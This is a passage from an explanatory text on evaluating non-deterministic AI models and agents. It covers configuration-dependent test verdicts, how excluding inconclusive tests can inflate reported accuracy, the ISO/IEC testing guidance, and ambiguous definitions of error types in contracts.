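| 4 | Consistent pass | 175 | 190 |
| 3 | Configuration-dependent pass | 111 | 38 |
| 2 | Inconclusive | 90 | 36 |
| 1 | Configuration-dependent fail | 76 | 38 |
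| 0 | Consistent fail | 43 | 204 |
| Missing at least one answer | Incomplete | 11 | 0 |

V-JEPA 2 shows that a model can be consistent without being accurate. It gave the same result under all four settings in 394 of the 506 tests, but it passed only 48.5% of the tests that ended in a pass or fail, about the rate expected from a coin toss.

Unlike the other kinds of inconclusive result, a 2–2 split would remain after more runs, because nothing in the test is random. A fifth setting would break the tie, but the model would still give different answers under different settings.

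Whether a split should be inconclusive depends on the requirement. If the specification requires the right answer under every setting, one wrong answer is a violation. Under that requirement, Cosmos 3 Nano passes 175 tests and fails 320, and none of the complete tests is inconclusive. If customers will use only one setting, the laboratory should judge only that one.

Some of the wrong answers may also come from runs that never exercised the test purpose. For example, a small set of frames may not include the moment when an object passes through a wall. The dataset doesn't record when the impossible event happens, so the researchers can't separate these runs from real failures.

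Huo and colleagues then left V-JEPA 2 unchanged but fixed a bug in its scoring program, which had been including meaningless zeros in an average. The fix changed the verdict category of 11 tests. Six got better and five got worse, so a developer who watched only the accuracy would have seen it rise only from 48.3% to 48.5%.

A deliberate change to the scoring had a larger effect. It moved 214 tests to a different category, 114 of them for the worse. Accuracy still appeared to improve:

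| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 228 | 226 |
| Tests failed | 242 | 216 |
| Inconclusive tests | 36 | 64 |
| Accuracy without inconclusive tests | 48.5% | 51.1% |
| Share of all 506 tests passed | 45.1% | 44.7% |

The model passed two fewer tests, but its accuracy rose because 28 more tests were inconclusive and were left out of the calculation. The same thing can happen when a laboratory leaves out an agent's inconclusive conversations. The problem is visible here because the share of tests that ended in a pass or fail was reported alongside the accuracy, and it fell from 92.9% to 87.4%.

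### Official guidance

ISO/IEC's technical report *Software and systems engineering* (2020), also known as TR 29119-11, gives guidelines on testing AI-based systems. It states that these systems can be non-deterministic and that their acceptance criteria are hard to specify. It describes the main challenge as the test oracle problem, in which testers struggle to determine the expected result and therefore whether a test has passed or failed.

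The document is an introduction for testers new to AI and, unlike an international standard, does not set requirements. Its clause on testing probabilistic and non-deterministic systems is less than a page long, which leaves little room for rules about the number of runs or the permitted error.

One of its methods is back-to-back testing, in which another version of the system supplies the expected results. For the shop's agent, this would require a judge that can recognize when two differently worded replies are equally good. Another method is A/B testing, which compares two systems statistically. It can show which of two agents resolves more requests, but both could still be below the 95% that R2 requires.

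Definitions of error types also conflict, which can make error limits in a contract ambiguous. ISO/IEC defines a false negative as reporting a failure when the test should have passed, and calls this a Type II error. Its example is a referee who disallows a valid goal for offside. *AgentAssay* calls the same mistake a Type I error. In medicine, a false negative usually means a missed disease, which corresponds to passing a faulty product. A contract that allows "5% false negatives" could therefore limit either kind of error, so "false pass" and "false fail" are much safer terms.

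ISO/IEC closed a periodic review of the guidelines in March 2026. It has started a separate series on testing AI, which includes the technical specification TS 42119-2, published in 2025.

Huo and colleagues, in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, find that there is no widely accepted standard for when an agent has been tested enough, and that each project judges for itself what failure rate is acceptable. The benchmarks support this finding, since Epstein describes the 95% threshold as his own judgement, and Khan and colleagues call all of their thresholds conventions. Two laboratories could therefore test the same agent equally carefully and both report a pass, but mean different things by it.
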